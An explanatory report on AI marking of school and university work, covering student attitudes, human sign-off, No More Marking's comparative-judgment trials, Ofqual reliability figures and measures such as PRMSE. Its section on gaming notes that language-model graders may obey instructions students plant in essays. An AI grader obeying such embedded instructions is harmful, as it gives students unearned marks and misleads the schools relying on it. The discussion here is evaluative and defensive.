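Other reports also describe student opposition to AI marking. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) says that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" to academics using AI in marking. Fischer (2025), in *Get students on board with AI for marking and feedback*, describes an "overwhelmingly negative" reaction, though only from a discussion in one course at the University of Warwick. Copeland cites studies in South Africa and South Korea that found distrust of AI grading among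 students. Teachers may be more receptive. Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025), in *‘They want You to Read Their Work’*, asked 12 teachers to try an AI feedback tool, and the teachers thought such tools could save time and make feedback less subjective.

People may also overestimate how accurate human marking is when they compare it with AI. No More Marking says that groups of students and teachers were "genuinely shocked" to learn about human error in marking GCSEs, the exams that students in England take at 16. A fair survey would tell people how often human markers disagree before asking which system they prefer.

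### Keeping people who know how to mark

Many examiners in England are practising teachers who mark for a few weeks a year and take what they learn back to their classrooms. Williamson warns that replacing them with AI could reduce expertise across the education system. Exam boards could offer training instead, but schools might give it a lower priority than live marking, and the funding might not last. Boards might also have too few people who know how to take over if the AI failed shortly before results day.

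Expertise also keeps standards up to date. Examiners' sense of what makes a good history essay comes partly from the discipline and changes with it. An engine trained on this year's marks would apply this year's judgment to later students until someone retrained it, and the board would need new human marks to do that. OPRAISE warns that once universities have moved staff and money away from marking, they may struggle to keep collecting good human marks or to reverse the decision.

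This argument supports plenty of regular human marking, but it doesn't require a person to decide every mark. Still, even a partial reduction would leave teachers with less marking experience. Suppose 5,000 examiners mark 500,000 scripts and the board gives four-fifths of the work to AI. Either each examiner marks 20 scripts instead of 100, or the board keeps only 1,000 examiners and the other 4,000 teachers lose the experience.

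Having people review AI marks may not preserve the skill of marking either. Williamson notes that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it themselves, especially if most of it is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking. Approving 100 AI marks does not give an examiner the same practice as marking 100 scripts.

### When the human decision is only a signature

A person can put their name on a mark without having decided it. According to legal research cited by Williamson, the AI is still the decision-maker if a person approves its decision without challenging it, for example on an employer's instructions.

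Jisc, a non-profit that provides digital services to British universities, ran a year-long trial of AI marking. Ten universities used a platform called Graide to produce marks and feedback, which academics confirmed before students saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026). Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) says the organisers set few rules but required a person to retain oversight wherever AI marked students' work. The trial raised the concern that this oversight could shrink to glancing at the essay and the AI's feedback before clicking "next", according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*.

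When a lecturer has two minutes per essay to approve the software's mark, their signature provides almost none of the benefits that justify human marking. The student has someone to complain to, but that person can't explain the mark without reading the essay properly for the first time. Nobody has given the work real attention, and the lecturer has had little practice at marking. Accountability may get worse, because the university can blame the lecturer and the lecturer can blame the software. Automated marking with appeals at least makes clear who or what decided the mark.

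A lecturer can only really decide a mark if they have enough time to read the essay and form a view of it, and the authority to overrule the AI. That reading is most of the work of marking, and Times Higher Education reports that keeping a person in the loop may not save time. A university that wants its lecturers to decide every mark should therefore budget for nearly as many hours as it spends on marking now.

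## The case for having people check a sample of the scoring

A school that can't have teachers mark all student work could still have them mark a sample. The teachers would do this without seeing the AI's results, and the school would then test the AI against their marks, rather than have people approve each AI score.

The main example is No More Marking, the company that advises schools to leave 90% of the judging to AI. It sells the system, charging £500 plus VAT for its history assessment, for example. It also ran and reported the trials described below.

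### How comparative judgment works

In comparative judgment, a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one, without giving either a mark. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* credits the method to Louis Thurstone, an American psychometrician of the 1920s, and argues that people compare two things much more reliably than they place one thing on a scale.

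A statistical model turns the choices into scores. It looks for the set of scores that best explains which scripts won and which lost. In a common version of the model, if script A has score a and script B has score b, then:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two equally good scripts each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. If script A leads script B by 1 unit on the model's scale, A's chance rises to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Not every pair has to be compared, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model can place A above C. No More Marking reports its results on a stretched scale that runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40 points.

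No More Marking's AI judges are language models that are given criteria and choose between two scripts. The company had first asked language models to mark scripts against a rubric, but they made errors it found baffling. According to its *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, those marks correlated at only 0.5 with the same pupils' scores on another assessment, while human comparative judgment routinely reaches 0.7.

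In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher studied GCSE English essays that people had scored by both comparative judgment and traditional marking. They found that the number of judgments could explain any advantage of comparative judgment, so comparing itself may add little. AI makes it easy to add judgments, but averaging them can't remove a bias they share, so the human judgments still matter.

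No More Marking's *An AI marking case study* shows how the 10% works in a class of 26. The company recommends ten judgments per script, or 260 in all. The teacher made 26 of them and the AI made the rest. Each judgment involves two scripts, so the teacher saw each pupil's work twice and the AI saw it 18 times. The 10% is therefore a share of the judgments, not of the pupils, and the same teacher can do both human checks of a pupil's work.

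### What the trials found

No More Marking calculates agreement by combining all the human and AI judgments into one scale, then checking whether the teacher in each human decision chose the script that ended up with the higher score. This makes the AI look slightly better than it should, because the teacher's decision helped to produce the scores.

The table shows results from No More Marking's *So, can AI assess writing?*, *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?* and *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, and from the history assessment and the single class. Pupils in Year 7 are 11 or 12 years old.

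| Assessment | Work judged | Human decisions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 7 non-fiction, early 2025 | 5,251 pupils, 44 schools | 3,640 | 81% |
| Year 6 redrafting, 2025 | 3,851 pupils, 73 schools | 3,825 | 82% |
| Years 7–9 writing, autumn 2025 | About 70,000 pieces, 177 schools | 133,983 | 83% |
| History, autumn 2025 | Just over 4,000 pupils, 25 schools | Not given | 77% |
| One Year 9 class, 2026 | 26 pupils | 26 | 62% |

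In an earlier Year 7 assessment judged only by people, the judges agreed with one another 87% of the time. Human judges typically agree about 85% of the time. The AI comes close to that on writing but falls further short on history, where content matters more.

The result for the single class shows how little a small sample can establish. Someone tossing a coin would match at least 16 of the teacher's 26 decisions about one time in six. The company's explanation, that the pupils were close in ability and most of the disagreements were small, is reasonable. It also reports a reliability of 0.88 for the class, but the AI made nine-tenths of the judgments, so that figure mostly shows that the AI was consistent. The evidence that the AI judges work as teachers do comes from thousands of decisions pooled across schools.

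The size of the disagreements matters as much as their number. In the autumn 2025 writing assessment, half of the 22,913 disagreements were over scripts no more than 15 points apart. Only 324, or 0.24% of all the human decisions, involved a gap of more than 80 points (two standard deviations).

The company reviewed the ten biggest disagreements from the Year 7 trial and blamed human error for all of them. Some teachers had clicked the wrong button, and others had been put off by poor handwriting. In the biggest disagreement of autumn 2025, one script was hard to read, but a typed transcription showed that it was well written. By then the company had assessed nearly 200,000 pieces and had attributed every very large disagreement to human error.

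That record is impressive, but the company was judging its own product. Its transcriptions also complicate the explanation about handwriting. No More Marking says in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that the AI sometimes improves a pupil's writing as it transcribes it, which can lead to a wrong judgment. If a messy script reads well in type, either the teacher was unfair to it or the AI improved it, and the only way to tell is to check the original page. The company says it has a system for catching these errors. A teacher who commented on the post said their school was considering limiting AI to 50% of the judging for young writers, partly for this reason.

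The company has also compared schools that used AI judges with schools that didn't. In a Year 3 assessment, both groups had an average score of 493. The standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 without, so the AI-judged group had fewer very high and very low scores. Schools chose which group to join, so the match in averages is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

### Double Marker

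Comparative judgment doesn't use a mark scheme, which is a problem for schools that want to mark mock GCSEs the way exam boards mark the real ones. No More Marking's *Solving GCSE mocks with Comparative Judgement* describes a system called Double Marker that tries to combine the two. In June and July 2026, 14 schools piloted it on Year 10 mock exams in English Language and Literature. It works as follows:

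1. The AI compares answers within each school and puts them on a scale.
2. The company takes 20% of the scripts from every school and compares them with one another, which puts all the schools on the same scale.
3. Teachers mark a selection of answers using the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks.
4. A program adjusts the AI's marks to bring them close to the teachers' marks and to remove any general harshness or generosity.
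5. If a teacher and the AI differ widely, a senior marker reviews the script and can overrule the AI.

Each teacher typically marked the equivalent of six or seven scripts. At that rate, a year group of 240 would need about 37 teachers to cover every script, so most answers in a group that size would be marked without a teacher reading them. This is much less human reading than in the company's standard system. In a letter drafted for schools to send to parents, No More Marking says that AI alone never determines a child's final mock grade. For a pupil outside the sample, teachers may have affected the grade only through their marks for other pupils, which shifted the scale.

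No More Marking's *Double Marker*, a guide for schools, says that 50 schools signed up for another round after the October half-term. The company says that heads of department found the marks accurate, but its account of the pilot gives no agreement figures. A proper test would need teachers' marks that weren't used to adjust the AI, because the adjustment itself moves the AI's marks closer to the teachers'. The company could adjust the AI using some of the teachers' marks and see how well it predicts the rest.

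### Failures nobody can predict

Daisy Christodoulou, the company's director of education, gives three reasons for keeping people involved in scoring, according to Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, an account of a podcast interview. AI may fail in ways that nobody can predict, students are less likely to try to trick the system if they know a person is involved, and teachers need to engage with students' work to develop professionally.

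An unexpected technical fault led to wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's 2025 state tests. According to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's education department, people check 10% of the AI's essay scores in grades 3 to 8, and in grade 10 a person also scores every essay. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a teacher in Lowell spotted the problem when preliminary results came out. One essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official thought it deserved 6.

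If the checkers had read a random tenth of all the essays, they would have seen about 140 of the wrongly scored ones, scattered among 75,000 essays, many with ordinary disagreements between the AI and the checker. A fault that affects 0.2% of essays barely changes the average agreement, so a programme is more likely to find it by investigating each very large gap between the AI's score and the checker's. The Lowell official suggested that checking 10% might not be enough, but checking more essays would help only if someone followed up the gaps.

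A sample is much better at catching widespread faults than rare ones. If an engine began scoring every essay half a point too high, a few hundred independent human scores would be enough to show it.

### Gaming the system

Older scoring engines favored long essays, which made them easy to fool. Christodoulou told Eedi that a later study got the top mark from the first AI essay marker, from the 1960s, by repeating the same paragraph 37 times. She would rather have a model that agrees with people 80% of the time and ignores length than one that agrees 95% of the time by rewarding it. A check on ordinary essays can miss this weakness if no student has tried to exploit it yet.

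Some of the old tricks seem not to work on language models. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) altered 545 short responses to a test of skills such as teamwork and rescored them with a system built on language models. Their employer, Acuity Insights, developed the system. Pasting in a second copy of the response lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. In an earlier study of a different kind of neural network, the same trick had raised scores by almost a point on a six-point scale. Padding the response with a restatement of the question's scenario made no real difference, and adding a stock sentence about being respectful raised the average slightly, to 3.28. The original responses averaged only 54 words, so the results may not hold for full essays.

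*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) also found that attempts to fool language models failed, but under easier conditions. The models only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer, and other AI systems had written the answers.

Language models may obey instructions written into the essay, a weakness that older engines didn't have. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, cite earlier research in which small changes in how a task was described shifted language models' scores substantially. They also examined the risk of planted instructions in their own study of essays from Estonia's national trial exams. A teacher who read such an instruction in an essay would probably recognise it as cheating.

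In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon say that Christodoulou has looked for a systematic way to game the company's AI judges and hasn't found one. This is weaker evidence than if people with something to gain had tried and failed, and they list resistance to gaming among the things they still need to work on. They also want to find out whether teaching changes once teachers and pupils know an AI is judging.

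When a reader asked about planted instructions, No More Marking replied that a person sees every script twice and can report any such instructions, and that schools can warn students of this. The warning should discourage crude tricks, but it would do less against well-chosen stock phrases, which might also impress a hurried teacher. It also depends on schools keeping the share of judging done by people, which they are free to change. No More Marking thinks an assessment could run with no human judging, though it advises schools not to do this routinely.

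### What teachers learn from a sample

Christodoulou compares marking to the routine work that turns junior lawyers into senior ones. Students may benefit from human marking too. The class of 26 said that knowing a person had read their work mattered more than they had expected, and that they could accept the AI's comments only if they knew their teacher agreed.

How much teachers learn depends on how closely they read. In the Year 7 trial, schools that shared out the judging needed only 5 to 10 minutes per teacher. One head of department did all the judging for 269 pupils in 72 minutes, or about 16 seconds per pair of scripts if she made the recommended one decision per pupil. *Comparative Judgement*, from the English exam board AQA, questions whether skimming is a good way to judge an extended essay. The teacher whose school was considering a 50% limit said that relying on AI had left staff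 seeing so few pieces of writing that they found it hard to gauge the year group's progress.

### An error in one student's score

A sample can show that scoring is accurate on average even when one student's score is badly wrong. If people check a random 10% of essays, an isolated error has a 90% chance of being missed. No More Marking's standard system offers more protection because a teacher compares every script with two others.

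Suppose a script deserves the average score of 500 but the AI's judgments put it at 420. A teacher compares it with two correctly scored scripts chosen at random, and always recognises the better one. If scores follow a bell curve, at least one of the teacher's choices has about a 73% chance of contradicting the scale. If the script's score is only 20 points too low, the chance falls to about 35%. Any disagreement would then involve a gap of 20 points or less, so it would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

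Someone has to act on even a large disagreement, because the teacher's two comparisons carry too little weight against the AI's 18 to correct the score by themselves. According to No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?*, schools receive a report that lists every disagreement from largest to smallest, so a teacher can start with the scripts most likely to have a wrong score.

Appeals can catch some of the remaining errors. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that thousands of Texas reading results improved after people rescored students' written answers. Estonia's final-year essay exam needs appeals even though at least two people mark every essay. Karjus and colleagues report that 60% of the 96 appeals in 2024 led to a higher score. But 7,672 students took the exam, so only about one in 80 appealed.

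Comparative judgment can make appeals harder. AQA points out that it is often hard to tell what the judges based their decisions on, which leaves a student with little to challenge. A school could solve this by having a teacher mark any appealed script against a rubric and explain the result.

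## How much human raters disagree, and what the disagreement means

When two examiners give the same essay 12 and 16 out of 20, at least one mark differs from the essay's true score. Researchers have measured such disagreements for more than a century. Their results vary widely, partly because some studied raters with no shared guidance while others studied trained examiners, and partly because some compared marks and others compared grades.

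### Raters without a shared mark scheme

In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott gave 200 American high school teachers the same two English papers and analysed 142 responses. According to *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011), the marks for a single paper could differ by 35 or 40 points out of 100, and 22 teachers failed a paper that the student's own teacher had passed.

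A range like that exaggerates the usual disagreement, because it depends entirely on the harshest and most generous teachers. If the marks followed a bell curve with a range of 40 points among 142 teachers, two teachers picked at random would typically differ by eight or nine points, which could still change a grade.

Starch and Elliott later repeated the study with other subjects. According to Meadows and Billington's review of research on marking reliability, Starch and Elliott expected marks to be more consistent in mathematics than in English but found that mathematics marks varied even more. One explanation they offered was that some teachers marked down an untidy script while others ignored its appearance.

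Brimi ran his own version in a single American school district, where 90 teachers had spent at least 18 hours learning to assess writing by a common set of traits, such as organisation and word choice. He gave them all the same student essay. The 73 who followed his instruction to mark it out of 100 gave it scores from 50 to 96. However, each teacher devised their own rubric from the traits, so they were not using a common mark scheme. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi acknowledges that the teachers' views may also have affected their marks.

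One essay can't show whether raters would rank a set of essays similarly. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) asked 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, to grade 300 papers by first-year college students. On a scale of nine grades, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and the median correlation between pairs of readers was only 0.31.

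Diederich and colleagues wanted to find out why educated people disagree about writing, so they left the readers to their own standards. Their figures therefore show how much raters differ without the efforts exam boards make to keep them consistent.

### What Ofqual's 52% measures

The 52% reliability figure that Progressay's developer gave for examiners in some subjects comes from *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira), which Ofqual presented in 2018. It is the probability that a candidate in combined English language and literature received the "definitive" grade, the one they would have got if every answer had received the mark senior examiners considered right.

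The data came from exam boards' routine checks on marking in summer 2017, mostly from seeds, the already-marked answers that boards slip into examiners' queues without identifying them. Rhead and colleagues had about 16.2 million comparisons between an examiner's mark for a seed and the definitive mark, and another 198,000 from double marking. They calculated the probability in four steps:

1. For each question, they measured how far examiners' marks were from the definitive marks, on average and in spread.
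2. They added these differences across questions to estimate the error in a candidate's total, on the assumption that errors on different questions are independent.
3. For each possible total, they used a bell curve to calculate how often errors of that size would move a candidate across a grade boundary.
4. They averaged the results, giving more weight to totals that more candidates had received.

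The 52% is therefore an estimate from a model. Nobody re-marked all the candidates' papers and counted how many grades changed.

The probability of getting the definitive grade was lowest in English language and literature, at 52%, and highest in mathematics, at 96%. Most mathematics questions carry few marks and have an objectively correct answer. In every qualification, the probability of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 95%. So in English language and literature, at least 43% of candidates would be exactly one grade away from the definitive grade, and fewer than 5% would be further away.

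Tes, an education magazine, pointed out that a student's college place may depend on getting a 4 instead of a 3 in GCSE English. It added that errors go both ways, so some students get a 4 when they arguably should have got a 3.

The probability also depends on how many marks separate one grade from the next. Suppose the differences between examiners' totals and the definitive totals have a standard deviation of four marks, and candidates are spread evenly within each grade. If each grade covers 10 marks, about 68% of candidates get the definitive grade. If each covers 20 marks, about 84% do, with the same quality of marking. Rhead and colleagues explain that grade boundaries are close together when an exam hasn't spread candidates out well. A low probability can therefore reflect the design of the exam as well as the marking.

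People also confuse this study with Ofqual's earlier research from 2016, which gave probabilities for single exam papers. Dickens reported on that research in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given ‘correct’ grade, Ofqual finds*. A qualification usually combines several papers, and errors on one partly cancel errors on another, so the chance of receiving the definitive grade is higher for the whole qualification.

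The estimates of marking consistency could be too low or too high. Senior examiners record only one definitive mark per answer, so the method counts every other mark as a miss, even one they would have accepted as legitimate. But some examiners may have remembered the right mark for a seed they had seen before, which would make marking look more consistent than it is.

England's examiners don't seem unusually inconsistent. In the international studies that Rhead and colleagues reviewed, exact agreement on six-mark questions ranged from 46% to 75%. England's exams fell within that range, with geography near the bottom, and their agreement rates changed little between 2013 and 2017.

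### Recent studies at universities

Mathematics marking looks much less consistent on hard questions. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers used the same detailed rubric to independently score 57 calculus quizzes from the University of California, Irvine, each with the same three questions. They gave the same score to about 45% of the 171 answers and often differed by several score levels.

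This result doesn't contradict Ofqual's 96% for mathematics. Yu and colleagues chose challenging questions, and students could earn partial credit for incomplete solutions. They also counted any difference in score as a disagreement, while the Ofqual study counted a difference only if it changed the grade once the scores for all the questions were added up.

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, examined how much raters agreed on separate parts of a rubric. Groups of two to five trained raters had scored 631 answers by German university students. In one economics task, students had to argue for and against using personalised nudges to save energy. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but can handle more than two raters.

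By the usual thresholds, agreement was at least tentatively acceptable for only 5 of 31 economics measures. Three of the five concerned whether the student had made a serious attempt, and the other two were overall scores. When raters judged whether an answer about nudging reached a clear conclusion, alpha was 0.04, barely above chance. Agreement was higher on the medical tasks, where it was acceptable for 32 of 72 measures. Many of the medical criteria covered only whether the student had mentioned a particular diagnosis or treatment.

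Raters agreed more closely on students' overall performance in economics, with alphas from 0.58 to 0.71 across the four tasks. Baumartz and colleagues suggest that overall scores may therefore be more suitable than individual criteria for judging a student's level. But they calculated each overall score by averaging a rater's decisions on the separate criteria, so some disagreements cancelled out. If a rater decided that a student hadn't made a serious attempt, every other criterion also received the lowest value, which would have brought overall scores closer together whenever raters agreed about such students. Averaging many unreliable decisions can produce a fairly reliable score, but this result doesn't show that raters would do as well if they skipped the criteria and scored by overall impression.

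### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements come from carelessness, such as a rater overlooking the last page of an answer. Others come from severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, define a severe rater as one who consistently gives lower scores than others regardless of quality. They distinguish severity from centrality, the habit of using only the middle of the scale. A rater with that habit gives weak work too much credit and strong work too little, even if their average score matches everyone else's.

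Rubrics cause disagreement when they leave decisions open. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, a Cambridge Assessment study, found that markers agreed less often when a mark scheme listed more creditworthy points than there were marks available. They also agreed less often on questions worth more marks. For questions worth up to 10 marks, agreement was close to what you would expect if each mark were a separate one-mark question. For example, two markers who agree on 95% of one-mark decisions will give the same total on a six-mark question only about 75% of the time, even if they are just as careful.

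Two rubrics can also lead to different scores for the same work. Yu and colleagues describe a student who had to find the local maximum of a function. The student made algebraic errors, found only one of the two critical points, and never stated the maximum value. A teaching assistant using a rubric with a few broad categories gave 2 points. An AI using a rubric that awarded credit for each step gave 5. The researchers considered each score defensible under the rubric used.

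Raters may also value different things. Diederich and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to individual readers. Most of the systematic differences came from five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good. There was still substantial agreement, and readers from other professions agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

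Ofqual's *Review of Quality of Marking in Exams in A Levels, GCSEs* (2013) accepts that some disagreement about long answers is unavoidable, because they have no single right answer and equally skilful examiners will sometimes differ. In *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring*, Gaudeau (2025) objects to the common practice of averaging raters' scores before training a scoring engine, which hides their disagreement. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 1, 3 and 5, but the first average is much better evidence of an essay's quality.

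A rater can also disagree with their own earlier mark. Gaudeau lists fatigue among the causes of inconsistent marking. People also struggle to distinguish work of nearly equal quality. According to *What We Know About Grading*, an early study found that this was one of the larger sources of variation in marks, along with teachers giving different weight to elements such as content and form. A teacher who can't reliably tell a 78 from an 80 might give the same essay either mark on different days.

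If raters re-mark work they no longer remember, the changes in their marks can show how much of their disagreement with others is noise. Suppose the average squared difference between two raters' marks is 5, and the average squared difference between one rater's marks on two occasions is 2. If all the raters are equally consistent, about 40% of the disagreement between them is noise that would appear even if one person marked everything. The other 60% comes from lasting differences between the raters, such as how severe they are or what they value.

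Whether a disagreement counts as an error depends on what the score is meant to represent:

- Overlooking a page is an error by any standard, and the rater would presumably correct it if someone pointed it out.
- Severity is an error if the programme promises every student the same standard, even if the severe rater can defend each mark.
- When a rubric leaves a question open and two raters settle it differently, neither has broken the rules. The fault lies with the rubric.
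- A rater who cares more about originality than structure has made no error unless the programme has decided how to weigh them.

Disagreement between examiners can be unfair even when each mark is defensible, because a student's result may depend on which examiner marks the script. True scores don't solve this problem, since they are averages over qualified raters, and hiring more raters from one of Diederich's schools of thought would change them. Someone has to decide which qualities the test should reward before anyone can say which raters are wrong.

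### What institutions do about it

Training and standardisation seem to reduce disagreement. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research suggesting that large rater effects are uncommon in the big, highly trained pools that testing companies employ. But the raters in the German study had discussed the criteria and compared trial scores before they began, and they still disagreed on most of the economics criteria.

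The form of training may matter too. Many examiners in Ofqual's *Quality of Marking Qualitative Research Study* (2014) worried that the move from meetings to online standardisation gave them too little chance to ask questions and clear up misunderstandings about the mark scheme. They were most concerned about papers with long answers, where examiners have the most to interpret.

Seeds let a board monitor examiners after training. If an examiner's mark for a seed is too far from the definitive mark, the board may offer guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking. Boards typically use seeds for about 5% of the work. That is enough to reveal an examiner who is always harsh, but it can't catch a single slip in an answer that isn't a seed.

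Seeding also assumes that the definitive mark is right. *Estimation of Inter-Rater Reliability* (2013) found that some of the variation on papers with long answers came from cases where most markers disagreed with the definitive mark. In those cases, a board might be correcting examiners whose marks were right.

Some boards also have two examiners mark a random sample of long answers independently. Rhead and colleagues describe two systems for choosing the final mark. In one, the second examiner is always senior, and that examiner's mark stands. In the other, the candidate gets the higher mark unless the two differ by more than an agreed amount. The second system is generous to candidates in the sample. If examiners' marks scatter around the true score with a standard deviation of four marks, the higher of two is about 2.3 marks too high on average. The limit on differences would reduce that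 advantage but not remove it. Averaging the two marks would reduce noise without raising marks overall.

Statistical adjustment can correct for severity after the scoring is finished. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe a widely used method called the many-facet Rasch model. For an essay, it works like this:

log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = essay quality − difficulty of the criterion − rater severity − threshold for score k

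The model estimates all of these from the scores, including how each rater uses the scale. Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. If a rater who is one unit more severe gives it a 3 or a 4, the score will be a 4 only about 27% of the time. The model adjusts for this difference when it estimates the essay's quality.

The adjustment works only if raters score some of the same essays. If only one rater scores a school's essays, the model can't separate the rater's harshness from the weakness of the essays. It also can't detect when a rater has missed a page, or determine whether originality should count for more than structure.

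Exam boards could get more agreement by setting questions that require less judgement. The Cambridge study found that agreement was about three percentage points higher for objective questions than for points-based questions worth the same number of marks, and the gap grew as the number of marks increased. But Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* says long answers test important higher-level skills, and Rhead and colleagues say their figures shouldn't push boards towards different kinds of questions. Replacing every essay with multiple-choice questions could make marking almost perfect, but the results might show a university little about how well its applicants write.

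### What a second rater adds

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much more reliable scores become when a programme averages independent ratings. If one rater's scores have reliability r, the average of k equally reliable raters has:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.70, the average of two such raters' scores has a reliability of 2 × 0.70 ÷ (1 + 0.70), or about 0.82. One rater's scores contain 70 parts real variation and 30 parts noise. Averaging two raters' scores halves the noise to 15 parts but leaves the real variation at 70, so the reliability is 70 ÷ 85, or about 0.82.

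The table compares this rater with one whose reliability is 0.31, the median correlation among Diederich's readers.

| Number of raters | One rater's reliability is 0.31 | One rater's reliability is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

About ten readers like Diederich's would match two raters who each have a reliability of 0.70. Training raters well can therefore be a better investment than adding more. Each additional rater also helps less than the one before. If one rater's reliability is 0.70, adding a second raises the reliability of the combined score by 0.12, and adding a third raises it by only 0.05, although each costs as much as the first.

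The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it fails if the second rater sees the first one's mark and moves towards it. It also counts any bias that raters share as real quality. Suppose that 10 of the 70 parts come from a shared preference for long words. The formula still predicts a reliability of 0.82 for two raters, but only 60 ÷ 85, or about 71%, of the variation in their average reflects the quality of the writing. Even with an unlimited number of raters, that share could not rise above 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%.

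### What follows from the fact that people disagree

When human raters disagree, there is less reason to treat any one rater's score as the standard. If an AI gives an essay 4 and a lecturer gives it 5, the difference alone doesn't show that the AI is wrong, or that a lecturer who changes the AI's score has corrected an error. This matters most for long answers, because there is much less reason to doubt the examiners of a mathematics paper made up of short questions.

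Disagreement among human raters doesn't show that AI is better unless we also know how accurate the AI is. A program that gave every essay a 3 would always agree with itself but would be useless. The 52% figure has the same limitation as an argument for AI marking. An AI that made errors of the same size as the examiners' would also reach 52%, so to show that an AI does better in that subject, its developer would have to compare its grades with definitive grades too.

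Disagreement between human raters can be a reason to get a second judgment, from a person or from a machine that makes different mistakes. If raters always agreed, a second one would add nothing. A second rater raises reliability by about 0.12 when a single rater's reliability is 0.70, but by only about 0.02 when it is 0.95.

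## Whether AI scores are as accurate as human scores

Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers judge an AI's accuracy by comparing its scores with human raters' scores. Some of the difference comes from the raters' own errors, and a fair test has to estimate how much.

### Correcting for raters' errors

Raters' errors limit how closely even a perfect AI can agree with them. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.70, and their errors are independent and equally large, each rater's correlation with the true scores is the square root of 0.70, or about 0.84. The same reasoning gives an estimate for an imperfect AI:

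correlation with the true scores = correlation with one rater ÷ √(correlation between two raters)

If the AI correlates with one rater at 0.75, its estimated correlation with the true scores is 0.75 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.90. That is higher than a single rater's correlation with the true scores, 0.84, and almost as high as the 0.91 that the average of two raters would reach.

The choice of raters can make the same AI look more or less accurate. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (2020), Loukina, Madnani and colleagues simulated scores for 10,000 responses. One set of AI scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with pairs of raters who often disagreed and 0.86 with pairs who mostly agreed.

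All of this assumes that the raters' errors are independent of one another and of the AI's. The formula can't detect a bias that the raters share, so it overstates the accuracy of an AI that has learned the same bias and understates the accuracy of one that hasn't.

Correlation also takes no account of general harshness or generosity. ETS researchers proposed a measure that does, called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, define it in a way that amounts to:

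PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between AI scores and true scores ÷ variance of the true scores)

A value of 1 means that the AI always gives the true score, and 0 means that it does no better than giving every essay the average score. Researchers estimate the raters' error from a sample of essays that two people have scored, then subtract it from the gap between the AI's scores and the raters' scores.

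In the example above, suppose a single rater's scores have a variance of 1.00, with 0.70 from true differences between essays and 0.30 from rater error. If the average squared gap between the AI's scores and one rater's is 0.44, subtracting the rater error of 0.30 leaves 0.14 for the AI's error. PRMSE is then 1 − 0.14/0.70, or 0.80. If the AI scored every essay half a point lower, its correlation with the true scores would still be 0.90, but its PRMSE would fall below 0.50.

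To find out how high PRMSE needs to be, Casabianca and colleagues deliberately worsened the AI's scores for one question in an English test for school pupils by adding noise. The question carried about 9% of the marks in a shortened version of the test. When PRMSE fell from 0.99 to 0.53, the share of pupils who received the same proficiency level as under human scoring fell from 99% to 90%. The researchers suggest avoiding AI scores with a PRMSE below 0.70 unless other evidence supports them. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they think the decision should depend on the stakes and on how much of the test the AI scores. They studied only one question, but an essay that decides a whole grade would need a higher PRMSE than one that carries 9% of the marks.

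### Essays from three universities

OPRAISE tested AI marking on 761 psychology essays that 125 students had submitted for assessment at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan between 2022 and 2025. In March 2026, the researchers used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark the essays out of 100, without giving the models any marked examples. They published a report in May, and *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

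The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays, then used each model's best prompt on the other 608. The table shows how often the AI's mark fell in the same degree band as the official mark. The bands are First (70 and above), upper second or 2:1 (60–69), lower second or 2:2 (50–59), Third (40–49) and Fail.

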